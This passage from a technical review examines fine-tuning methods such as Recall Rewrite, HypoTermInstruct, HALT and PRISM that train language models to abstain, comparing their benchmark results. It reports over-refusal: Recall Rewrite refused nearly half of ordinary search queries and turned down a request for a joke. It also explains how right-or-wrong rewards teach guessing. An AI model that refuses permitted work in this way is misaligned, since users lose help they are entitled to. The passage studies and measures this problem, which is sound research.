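UnknownBench, introduced in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tests refusals more directly. It has three sets of questions, each half unanswerable and half ordinary. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA have false premises, such as which plants most like playing computer games. Those in NEC are about invented things, such as the ingredients of "Iron Soy Jelly". Those in RefuNQ are real search queries with a noun replaced by an invented word.

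Becker and colleagues' results also imply what share of the ordinary questions each model refused.

| Questions | Original answers: unanswerable refused (%) | Original answers: ordinary refused (%) | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable refused (%) | Recall Rewrite: ordinary refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57 | 12 | 64 | 23 |
| NEC | 44 | 12 | 66 | 27 |
| RefuNQ | 51 | 24 | 79 | 47 |

Recall Rewrite refused more of the unanswerable questions in every set, but it also refused about twice as many ordinary ones. On RefuNQ it refused nearly half of the ordinary search queries. Some of these refusals were justified, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 answered only 54% of these queries correctly, and models of 7 to 13 billion parameters answered 24% to 38%, so a 4-billion-parameter model would probably get many of them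 wrong. To find out how many refusals were mistakes, Becker and colleagues would need to check how the other model answered the queries that Recall Rewrite refused.

The share of questions the model handled properly, by refusing the unanswerable ones and attempting the others, fell by 1.8 points on FalseQA but rose by 3.8 on NEC and 2.6 on RefuNQ. So the model mainly refused more often, and became at most modestly better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

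*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three other models fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained 89.3% of the time when given search results, compared with 35.7% for its baseline, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. For all three models, the trade-off between abstaining and answering was roughly one that models without this training could already achieve.

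### Whether other abilities suffered

Becker and colleagues tested general ability on the three benchmarks from earlier comparisons and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. All scores are percentages.

| Training answers | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 83.6 | 57.5 | 54.4 | 69.8 |
| FLAME | 87.8 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 69.4 |
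| Evidence Rewrite | 85.6 | 82.6 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 68.2 |
| UNIT-cut | 83.0 | 81.6 | 56.6 | 52.6 | 68.5 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.3 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 68.9 |

The average fell by only 0.9 points with Recall Rewrite, but that conceals losses of 2.3 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on IFEval.

Becker and colleagues attribute the GSM8K loss to random variation between training runs. The Recall Rewrite model never refused a problem, and its mistakes were ordinary slips in reasoning. But the model trained on the original answers solved 102 problems that the Recall Rewrite model missed, while the Recall Rewrite model solved 71 that the other missed. A paired comparison gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.3 to −0.4 points for the change in score, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain the loss (p ≈ 0.02, before correcting for testing on four benchmarks). Every model trained on edited answers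 also scored below the one trained on the originals. Either the original run was lucky, or editing the answers slightly harmed arithmetic. Repeating the training several times could show which explanation is right.

The IFEval loss has a clearer cause, which is that Recall Rewrite refused 30 of the prompts. On those prompts, the other model succeeded 20 times and Recall Rewrite 4 times. This difference of 16 accounts for all but one of the 17 prompts by which Recall Rewrite's total was lower. One of the refused prompts asked for a short joke about someone who works at the US tax agency.

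The model probably learned this from mistakes in its training data. GPT-5-mini had written refusals in place of the answers to "Tell me a funny joke!" and to a logic puzzle that needed no outside knowledge. In 114 of the 302 refusals, it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that require knowledge. Becker and colleagues suggest never refusing when no claim has been removed, but that would fix only seven of them.

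*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how such mistakes can spread. If a training set contains similar questions, some with answers and some with refusals, the model has trouble telling which to refuse and declines questions it could answer. A training set would have this problem if it contained a refusal for one joke request and a joke for another.

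Becker and colleagues found that both models do equally well on the remaining prompts, which shows that Recall Rewrite can still follow instructions when it responds, but not that it is equally useful. When a user asks for a joke, it may refuse where the other model would have written one, even though the training was not meant to change how the model writes jokes. Judged by usefulness, over-refusal on creative tasks is a capability regression, even if the underlying skill is intact.

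The remedy depends on whether Recall Rewrite can still write jokes and poems. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a second pass in which the model must answer the questions it refused the first time. If Recall Rewrite wrote acceptable jokes and poems in such a pass, correcting the refusal examples might be enough. Becker and colleagues do not report this test.

The model may also have learned to refuse some programming requests, since code appears in 31% of the training refusals but only 14% of the other training answers. HumanEval+ shows no loss, but it gives the model ten attempts at each task, so it could miss even frequent refusals.

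## HypoTermInstruct: 800 training runs with questions about invented terms

ConfQA and Recall Rewrite both start by finding out what a particular model knows, so a developer has to repeat that work for every new model. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel skip this step by asking about things that don't exist, which no model can know about. Their training set, HypoTermInstruct, teaches a model to say that it has no information about an invented technology or social trend. They hope the model will learn to notice missing knowledge in general, rather than which questions to decline.

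They had some reason to expect this. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those training answers all admit ignorance, the model might also admit ignorance on other unfamiliar questions.

### Inventing the terms and writing the answers

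The terms come from an earlier test, *HypoTermQA*, for which Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) had GPT-3.5 list 20 popular topics and invent 50 terms for each from common words. They discarded any term that turned up in a Google search. For the new version, HypoTermQA-Enhanced, they also searched Bing, Brave and Dolma, a large open collection of training text, and looked for variant spellings. That left 676 terms.

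Llama-3.1-405B then wrote questions that combine an invented term with a real one. One example is how bad publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-405B wrote the training answers. Their prompt defined the real term and labelled the invented one as unknown, so they did not have to work out which term was invented. The answer to the publicity question is an explanation of publicity followed by "I do not have information about the concept of Information Cascade Flux".

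The example also shows a weakness of the method. "Information cascade" is a real term in economics for people copying one another's decisions, so an ideal reply would probably mention it. The training answer instead teaches the model to stop at the unfamiliar phrase.

The researchers kept an answer only if it mentioned both terms, admitted not knowing the invented one, and did not deny that the real one exists. Some of the remaining questions contain only real terms, so the model is also trained to give answers. The 8,961 training questions cover 16 topics and 544 invented terms. The researchers reserved two other topics, technology and social media, for the final test.

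### Four hundred matched pairs

The control mixture has 68,856 examples from seven general instruction datasets. The experimental mixture replaces 8,961 of them, or 13%, with HypoTermInstruct examples, one for each training question. Each of the seven datasets shrinks by roughly the same proportion.

The researchers used four starting models: the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. For each one, they drew 100 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes and the size of the LoRA matrices. They trained one model on each mixture with every combination, which makes 800 runs and 400 pairs. For each pair k, the quantity of interest is

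dₖ = score with HypoTermInstruct − score of the control

and the researchers report the median of the 100 differences for each starting model.

Both models in a matched pair get the same amount of training with the same settings, so any difference in their scores comes from the data or from luck in training, and the luck should largely cancel out over 100 pairs. A single before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of the new examples with that of fine-tuning in general, which can change a model's style or make it forget things regardless of the data. Using many settings also guards against a result that depends on one setting happening to suit the new data.

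The swap removes 8,961 general examples as well as adding new ones, so a model might follow instructions worse simply because it was trained on fewer general examples. All the pairs were also tested on the same questions, and the two test topics contain only 62 invented terms. The results are therefore strong evidence that an effect holds across settings, but weaker evidence that it would hold on other questions.

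The learning rates also vary by a factor of 1,000, and training at the lowest rates probably changes the model very little. The medians may therefore understate both the gains and the losses a developer would see with an effective setting.

### Large gains for Gemma and small changes elsewhere

The main score, the HypoTerm Score, is the percentage of questions with an invented term for which the model's answer passes the three checks used on the training answers. Llama-3.3-70B grades the answers, and its grades matched the researchers' judgments 97.2% of the time on 400 answers. The best of the 15 models the researchers tried without this training, Llama-3.1-405B, scored only 20.7%.

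The table gives the median changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the direction and relative size of the differences within pairs. The two IFEval scores are the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction and the share of individual instructions it follows.

| Starting model | HypoTerm Score | FActScore | MMLU | IFEval, prompts | IFEval, instructions | Safety |
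|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | +0.19* | +0.39* | −0.26 | −0.28* | −0.36* | −1.87* |
| Llama assistant | +1.15* | +0.86* | −0.26* | −0.46 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| Gemma base | +24.95* | +0.69* | −0.35* | 0.00 | +0.54 | −2.29* |
| Gemma assistant | +25.91* | +0.61* | −0.31 | +0.55 | +0.30 | −0.46 |

Both hallucination scores rose by statistically significant amounts for all four starting models, but a significant gain can still be small. The 0.19-point gain for the Llama base model is one more good answer in about 500.

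MMLU fell in all four rows, and significantly in two, so a small loss is likely to be real. The models had to write out their reasoning and answers, which tests the trained behaviour better than reading off the probability of each option. The median loss was about a third of a point, but it could be far larger with unlucky settings. In the pair of Gemma assistants with the biggest gap on MMLU, the control scored 48.2% and the model trained with HypoTermInstruct scored 32.2%. A developer who used this method would therefore need to run the regression tests on the final model rather than rely on the median.

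It is unclear why Gemma gained so much more than Llama. Gemma may have had more room to improve. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, and counted any answer that wasn't an abstention as a hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated 7.3% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 73.3%. Gemma-3-4B, the size used here, reached 90% on the medical terms. But no untreated model came close to a perfect HypoTerm Score, so Llama probably had plenty of room to improve too. Jung and Gonen ask directly about the invented term or name, whereas in HypoTermQA it comes up near the end of a question about something else. Llama may therefore do well on PhantomBench and still do badly on HypoTermQA.

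### Whether the lesson carries over to real facts

The test closely resembles the training data, so the large gains don't establish Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel's claim that the training produces a general awareness of the limits of knowledge. The test's topics and invented terms are new to the model, but Llama-3.1-405B wrote both sets of questions from the same template, and the score rewards exactly what the filter required. Gemma's 25-point gain is good evidence that it learned to do this exercise with new terms. The FActScore on ordinary biographies rose by less than a point for every starting model.

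The Gemma and Llama results cast doubt on whether even that small gain comes from caution about invented terms. The Gemma assistant's HypoTerm Score rose more than 20 times as much as the Llama assistant's, but its FActScore rose less. If caution carried over from invented terms to real people, I would expect Gemma's FActScore to have risen more.

Other features of the data could explain the gain. Three much larger models wrote the new examples and were given definitions to work from. Those examples also replaced general data that may have contained facts unfamiliar to the models being trained. A third mixture, with new examples about real terms only, would help separate these explanations.

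The researchers think the model trained with HypoTermInstruct has learned to stop where it would otherwise start making things up, and they cite two biographies of the singer Liam Payne as evidence. Both wrongly call him an actor. The control model goes on to invent film roles, and its biography contains 49 claims and has a FActScore of 9.8%. The trained model stops after 12 claims and scores 83.3%. But the researchers took this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in FActScore, and the training changed the median length of biographies by at most about 3%, so stopping early was not typical.

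An independent experiment suggests which errors this sort of training can reduce. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked the flow of information from the subject of a question to the answer in Llama-3-8B, then divided the model's errors into two kinds by how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the error depended on something the model associates with the subject, as when it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. A small change meant that the model had hardly used the subject, as when it guesses about an obscure person.

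Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to guesses of this second kind and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to such guesses but only 28% of those that had led to errors based on associations. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it was no better than chance at telling association errors from correct answers.

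Questions about invented terms are more like questions about the obscure person than questions about Obama. Training on them may therefore do little about errors on familiar subjects, where the model has relevant knowledge but uses it wrongly. It could still reduce many other errors, since guesses that hardly used the subject made up 84% of the errors in Cheang and colleagues' data, and about 70% even for the most popular subjects.

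Jung and Gonen provide some evidence for the broader claim. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rates for invented things correlated strongly with those for rare real things (0.78) and weakly with those for common ones (0.31). But they compared existing models, so this doesn't show that training a model on invented things would make it abstain more often on real ones.

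### Answer length and over-refusal

HypoTermInstruct made Gemma's answers on the HypoTerm test 42% to 49% longer, while Llama's stayed about the same length. The researchers think Gemma learned to say more about the real term while declining to describe the invented one. On the other tests, answer length mostly changed little, so the gains in FActScore probably don't come from shorter biographies.

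To check for over-refusal, the researchers looked at test questions that contain only real terms. They counted how often a model said it had no information about a term and how often it failed to mention the term at all. The last column shows the change in how often it gave a substantive answer. All figures are statistically significant median changes in percentage points.

| Starting model | Said it had no information | Left the term out | Gave a substantive answer |
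|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | +0.10 | −1.99 | +1.55 |
| Llama assistant | +0.19 | −1.65 | +1.36 |
| Gemma base | +1.84 | −5.19 | +2.33 |
| Gemma assistant | +1.41 | −3.01 | +0.87 |

Explicit refusals of real terms rose by less than two points, even for Gemma, which became much more likely to reject invented ones. This is better than the result for the Recall Rewrite model, which refused about twice as many ordinary questions as its comparison model. Gemma evidently learned to distinguish real terms from invented ones, rather than to refuse every question of this form.

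However, the real terms all have Wikipedia articles, and the invented ones are strings of common words such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". A model could tell many of the invented terms from the real ones by how they sound. Real terms that sound invented, such as the name of a new product or a small company's software, would be a harder test. The table also doesn't show whether the additional substantive answers were correct.

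### A late signal, and its cost in reasoning

The researchers examined the trained models' internal states to find out how the new behaviour works. One method, the logit lens, converts the values at each layer into a prediction of the next word. They applied it to two Llama models, a control and one trained on HypoTermInstruct, when each had described Liam Payne as an English singer and songwriter and was about to name a third occupation. In both models, "actor" became a likely next word just before the final layers. The final layers then made "actor" even more likely in the control model but switched to "musician" in the other, a change the researchers call a "Late-Stage Intervention".

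The same mechanism may harm reasoning. On an MMLU question about whether a president's order is constitutional, the control version of Gemma switched to "not" in the last layer and reached the right answer. The model trained with HypoTermInstruct kept the affirmative and answered incorrectly. The researchers treat both cases as illustrations, because they can't reliably trace a whole answer to one early word. They also suggest that multiple-choice tests may encourage overconfidence by forcing a model to choose. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain a mistake like the one on the MMLU question.

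The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. After fine-tuning, probes distinguished real terms from invented ones more accurately, particularly in the later layers. The direction that marks an invented term was almost perpendicular to the directions that mark harmful requests and hard questions, with average cosine similarities of about 0.02 or less. The researchers conclude from this that the model can become more humble without losing knowledge or its ability to recognise harm.

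Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found less separation in another model, Qwen3-4B. They compared its internal values on pairs of questions that differ only in the part that should cause an abstention, such as a real or a fictional novel. The directions for missing knowledge and for harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.19, nearly ten times what is typical of two random directions in a space of that size. The overlap also affected the model's answers. When they subtracted the harmful-request direction while the model was running, it named a made-up actress in reply to a question about a fictional film character. The two studies used different models and methods of finding the directions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the near-zero similarities in Llama and Gemma don't show that abstention and safety are independent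 in general.

The last analysis compares the matrices that LoRA adds in paired runs. In Gemma, these matrices were similar in most parts of the attention mechanism but differed sharply in the part that produces its output. In Llama, they differed almost everywhere. The researchers infer that Gemma learned the behaviour through a small local change, while Llama used up much of the limited capacity of its added matrices. They think this explains why Llama improved only slightly and became worse at following instructions.

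The existing runs could test this explanation. They used matrices with ranks from 4 to 64, and a higher rank gives the matrices more capacity, so if the explanation is right, Llama's losses should shrink as the rank rises. The researchers do not report that comparison. It would also help to know how much the matrices differ between two control runs, since a low similarity could partly reflect random variation in training.

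### The fall in safety scores

The largest losses in the main results were in safety, which the researchers measured with harmful prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Scores fell by 1.87 and 2.29 points for the two base models. *HypoTermInstruct*, an earlier summary by Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel that covered only the two assistants, had described the safety shifts as negligible. The researchers found the significant losses when they added the base models.

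The researchers suggest that the training teaches a model to decline when it lacks knowledge and to be as helpful as possible otherwise. A model usually knows something about a harmful topic, so it helps, and the new examples contain no refusals of harmful requests that would counteract this. The assistants' safety declined less, probably because they had already had safety training.

The researchers reply that SFT is not meant to make a model safe, and they expect the safety training that developers normally add afterwards to restore what was lost. This is reasonable for a developer who uses the examples early in post-training, though the researchers did not run a later stage to check. It is less reassuring for someone repairing a finished assistant, because the small round of training would then come last. The relevant results for that use are those of the two assistants, whose safety scores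 fell by 0.46 and 0.58 points, though neither fall was statistically significant. Adding some refusals of harmful requests to the mixture might prevent such falls, but the researchers leave these combinations to future work.

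## HALT and PRISM: training with an adjustable trade-off

ConfQA gives a developer two levels of caution, one with its prompt and one without, while Recall Rewrite gives only one. Two other methods let the developer choose the level through training. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2025) varies how severely the training answers are cut. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the answers and varies the weight of a penalty on risky facts.

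### How HALT edits a model's own answers

HALT keeps the correct parts of an answer, whereas ConfQA's training replaces the whole answer with an admission of uncertainty. HALT also starts from the base model's own answers instead of the human-written ones that Recall Rewrite uses.

1. Show the base model four example prompts with answers, then sample five answers to a new prompt.
2. Split each answer into fragments. A fragment is a single fact in a biography, and a step or line in a mathematical solution or a program.
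3. Have a larger model, Llama-3-405B, mark the wrong fragments by comparing them with a reference, such as a Wikipedia article or a worked solution.
4. Rank the five answers by the share of their fragments that are correct, and pick one according to a threshold, α.
5. If the answer is a biography, delete the wrong facts. If its steps build on one another, cut everything from the first error onwards and write "Unsure from here".
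6. Train the base model on the edited answers.

HALT picks the answer at position αN, rounded up, from N sampled answers ranked from worst to best. For five answers, α = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the second, third and fourth worst. (The paper's description of the experiments puts each choice one rank higher.) A lower α selects a worse answer, which contains more errors and so loses more of its text, and the model learns to stop sooner.

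One training question asks what fraction of a rectangle a triangle fills if both have a base of 8 and a height of 5. In one answer, the model correctly gives the formula for the triangle's area and calculates areas of 20 for the triangle and 40 for the rectangle, but then says the fraction is "20 square units". Llama-3-405B marks the third line as the last correct one, so the training answer keeps the first three lines and ends with "Unsure from here".

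HALT has two main scores:

correctness = correct fragments / fragments given

completeness = correct fragments / fragments wanted

Correctness is a form of precision, and completeness measures coverage. The combined score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2 × correctness × completeness / (correctness + completeness). The table shows the training answer at each threshold and its scores, calculated as if a full solution had four steps.

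| α | What the training answer contains | Correctness (%) | Completeness (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Formula, triangle's area, "Unsure from here" | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.6 | Formula, both areas, "Unsure from here" | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| 0.8 | Full solution, ending in ½ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At α = 0.6, the answer scores 75% for completeness even though it omits the fraction. A student might find those three lines useful, but they wouldn't help someone who only wanted the result.

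Franzmeyer and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand in each domain and found that Llama-3-405B had misjudged about 3% of the facts in biographies and 15% of the lines of code. As a result, some training answers stop too early and others contain errors.

### What HALT gains and gives up

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained four models on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory programming problems. Each cell below gives the combined score, in percent, after ordinary SFT, followed by the score with HALT.

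| Model | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23 / 28 | 30 / 35 | 70 / 68 | 33 / 35 |
| Llama-3-70B | 26 / 33 | 68 / 68 | 80 / 81 | 44 / 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 / 9 | 42 / 41 | 71 / 74 | 34 / 44 |

For Mistral-7B, HALT lowered the score by one to three points on biographies, mathematics and medicine. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that HALT improved on the methods they compared it with by an average of 4%. Against ordinary SFT alone, HALT did better in seven of these 15 comparisons and worse in seven.

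HALT scores much higher when completeness counts only the fragments that the base model could already get right. It then equals or beats ordinary SFT for every model and domain, and Llama-3-70B's score on biographies rises from 35% to 68%. This version of the score fairly tests whether a model has learned its own limits, though the version in the table is closer to what a user would notice.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found that lowering the threshold α raised correctness and reduced completeness, as intended. Changing α moved correctness by about 17% in either direction for Llama-3-70B and about 12% for Llama-3-8B.

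To check that HALT removes the right fragments, the HALT paper compared it with a method that cuts answers to the same length without regard to errors. For Llama-3-8B, this trimming scored 8% on mathematics, against HALT's 35%. But on medical questions the two methods scored within two points of each other for all four models, so there is little sign that HALT learned where to stop in medicine. The paper's version of IDK training, which abstains from whole answers, did badly on long answers. With Llama-3-70B it scored 19% on coding, compared with 41% for HALT.

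The main result comes from one Llama-3-70B model trained on all four domains at α = 0.4, the most cautious setting. Its average correctness was 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. Its completeness was only 25%. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe this as 53% of the completeness after ordinary SFT, which implies that the ordinary model's completeness was about 47%.

On these averages, for every 100 fragments wanted, the ordinary model gives roughly 47 correct and 45 wrong ones, and the HALT model roughly 25 correct and 4 wrong. HALT loses about 0.5 correct fragments for each error it removes, while cutting fragments at random would lose about 1. The HALT model has learned something about which fragments to withhold, but most of the fall in errors comes from writing less. The combined score, calculated from the same averages, falls from about 49% to 39%, so a developer who chose a setting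 by that score would reject the model that produced the headline result.

Training a model on its own answers instead of reference solutions also lowers its correctness on mathematics, even when nothing is removed from the answers. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained four models both ways, using the best of five answers that each model had generated. Correctness was five or six points lower with the models' own answers in all four cases. For Llama-3-70B, it was 76% instead of 81%.

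### The size of HALT's training set, and its test of general ability

Franzmeyer and colleagues do not say how many training examples they used in any domain. They cite LIMA's 1,000 examples to argue that a small set can be enough, and the sizes of their source datasets limit how many different prompts they could have used. The mathematics problems come from MATH, which has 7,500 training problems according to *Embedding Self-Correction as an Inherent Ability in Large Language Models* (2024). The programming problems come from the introductory level of APPS. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) lists 3,639 of these, including 1,000 in the test set. The medical source, MedExQA, is smaller, with 940 test questions according to *Mind the Gap* (2025). The combined model used equal shares of the four domains, so it probably learned from no more than about 4,000 different prompts.

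The test of general ability is weak because all 578 prompts come from the four trained domains, leaving out tasks such as translation or letter writing. GPT-5 compared answers from Llama-3-70B trained with HALT at α = 0.6 with answers from the base model, and preferred HALT's 50.8% of the time. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that HALT does not harm general instruction following. But HALT won 66.0% of the comparisons on biographies and only 41.8% to 45.4% in the other three domains. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the judge may have penalised abstentions. This is plausible, but a user who wanted a finished program might also mark down an answer that abstains.

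We don't know whether HALT damages abilities outside its four domains. Running IFEval on the model at each threshold would be an easy first check, since Recall Rewrite's over-refusal on creative tasks showed up in its IFEval results.

### How PRISM penalises risky facts

PRISM changes how strongly a model learns the facts in its training answers. Xu and colleagues break each answer into individual facts and locate the words that state them. They then give each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher when its facts have less support. A sentence that relies on a riskier earlier sentence takes on that sentence's score. For example, if a biography names the wrong university, a later sentence about the person's years there is risky too.

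The full loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log pₜ + λ × (1/F) Σ mₜ gₜ hₜ rₜ × [−log(1 − pₜ)]

The first term is ordinary SFT, where pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t of the training answer and N is the number of tokens. The second term is the penalty, which grows as the model becomes more certain of a risky token. Its parts are as follows:

- λ is the weight that the developer chooses.
- F is the number of tokens in passages that state facts.
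- mₜ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others.
- rₜ is the risk of the sentence.
- gₜ is 1 if the token is already the model's most likely choice, and otherwise 0.
- hₜ is 1 if the token would still be the most likely choice after its probability fell from pₜ to pₜ(1 − rₜ), and otherwise 0.

When the probability of the risky token falls, the alternatives gain in proportion to their current probabilities. If q is the probability of the leading alternative, hₜ is 1 when

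pₜ(1 − rₜ) ≥ q × [1 − pₜ(1 − rₜ)] / (1 − pₜ)

Suppose a training answer gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The model, treating each year as one token, assigns a probability of 70% to 1932 and 20% to 1934. If the risk is 0.4, the reduced probability of 1932 is 42%, and 1934 rises to about 39%. 1932 is still the most likely year, so the penalty applies. Its size is 0.4 × −log 0.3, or about 0.48, before multiplying by λ/F. If the risk is 0.5, 1932 falls to 35% and 1934 rises to 43%, so the penalty doesn't apply.

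Oddly, this condition exempts the riskiest facts from the penalty, because a token with a risk of 1 would fall to zero, so hₜ is always 0. The first term of the loss still trains the model to repeat these facts. Xu and colleagues added the condition to stop the penalty from steering the model towards an answer that differs from the training data. That makes sense if the training answer is true but poorly supported, but if it is false, the different answer may be the right one.

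PRISM also doesn't teach a model to abstain. Its penalty makes the model less certain of a risky fact but doesn't give it anything else to write, so any drop in errors should come from more accurate answers rather than from fewer answers.

### Factual gains and general ability as the weight grows

Xu and colleagues tried four weights on Qwen3-4B-Base. The factual average covers three tests, and the general average covers MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. All scores are percentages.

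| λ | Factual average | General average | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.01 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 53.4 |
| 0.1 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 51.8 |
| 1.0 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 54.5 |

They read this as a trade-off in which a heavier penalty tends to help with facts but interferes with ordinary learning, so they recommend a small weight. The best they tried was 0.1. There is some evidence for the interference, since MMLU was three points lower at λ = 1.0 than with ordinary SFT, too large a drop for the choice of questions to explain in a test of that size. But there is very little evidence that a heavier penalty helps with facts. The factual average stayed within half a point of ordinary SFT at every weight, and was below it at 0.01 and 0.5.

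Much of the change in the general average comes from IFEval, which fell by seven points at λ = 0.01, a tenth of the penalty's recommended weight. That drop looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty. Without IFEval, the general average at all four weights is at least as high as with ordinary SFT. Several runs at each weight would show how much of the curve is due to the penalty.

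Xu and colleagues also compared PRISM at λ = 0.1 with ordinary SFT on two larger base models. PRISM raised the factual average by 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also raised the general average, by 3.9 and 0.7 points, but these averages combine gains and losses. Qwen's gain came entirely from IFEval, where the ordinary SFT model had scored 45.7%, far below the smaller Qwen model. Llama gained seven points on HumanEval and lost three on MMLU. MMLU is a much larger test, so the loss is the more reliable result, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that PRISM improves factual accuracy "without degrading general evaluations".

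The factual tests are also limited because none of them measures how often a model states falsehoods from memory. In PopQA and TriviaQA, the model received five retrieved passages with each question. The third test checks whether an answer agrees with a supplied text.

PRISM's training set is also large. Xu and colleagues trained on 265,568 conversations, more than 70 times as many as Becker and colleagues used for Recall Rewrite, and extracted about 3.3 million facts from them. The loss could be applied to a few thousand examples, but the experiments don't show whether such a light penalty would have any effect with so few.

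### Choosing a setting

Developers can expect to lose correct content when they lower α in HALT, and they risk losing general ability when they raise λ in PRISM. The first loss is easier to manage because users can see that an answer stops early and look elsewhere for the rest. They would have no such warning if a model had become slightly worse at science or at following instructions.

A low α suits a reference tool in medicine or law, where a professional can fill the gaps and a false statement could do serious harm. By the rough count above, HALT's most cautious model is the better choice if a wrong statement does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. A higher α makes more sense for first drafts that someone will check anyway. The developer has to choose α before training, because each value requires its own model.

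Deleting the uncertain part of a program is rarely useful, because an incomplete program usually doesn't run. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a variant that keeps the whole answer and marks everything from the first likely error as "Uncertain". With Llama-3-70B at α = 0.6, the unmarked parts were about as reliable as HALT's shortened answers, and the full answers were about as complete as those from ordinary SFT. A programmer could then review the marked lines instead of writing them from scratch.

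PRISM is for developers who are already fine-tuning a base model on hundreds of thousands of answers, cannot verify them all and do not want the model to abstain more. For them, λ = 0.1 is a reasonable starting point, and Xu and colleagues' results give no reason to go higher. A lower learning rate may be a simpler way to protect general ability, and *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, 2026) recommends trying that first when adapting a model to a specialist field. For developers with only 3,000 examples who want the model to make fewer false claims from memory, there is more evidence for HALT.

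## Reinforcement learning on small sets of questions

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer must decide before training which questions the model should decline, and that decision becomes outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this because a grader scores new answers from the model throughout training. In several experiments, RL lost far fewer correct answers per error removed than ConfQA or Recall Rewrite did. But most of these experiments used more than a few thousand questions, and the one that clearly did not found that RL can also teach a model false facts.

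### How group-based training works

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats a short cycle.

1. The current model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

   A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

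4. Training makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative one less likely. A cap limits each change, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The advantage applies to everything the model wrote, including any reasoning before the final answer. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

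### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times and is right once, abstains twice and is wrong five times. In eight attempts at an easier question, it is right five times, abstains twice and is wrong once. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the resulting advantages.

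| Question and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, right-or-wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Hard, three-way | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Easier, right-or-wrong | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Easier, three-way | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The right-or-wrong reward scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer and strongly reinforces a lucky guess, so the model learns to guess however unlikely it is to be right. With the three-way reward, abstention becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and less likely when the reverse is true. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better only if p is above 50%.

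A developer can move that threshold by changing a, the reward for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above (1 + a)/2, which is 25% for a = −0.5 and 75% for a = 0.5.

### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of reward in *TruthRL*. (They are a different group from the Wei and colleagues who made SimpleQA.) They took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already trained as assistants, and trained them further on questions from CRAG, but do not say how many questions they used. They did not train on the other three test sets below. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require combining several facts. Each cell gives Llama's percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers when it had no search results.

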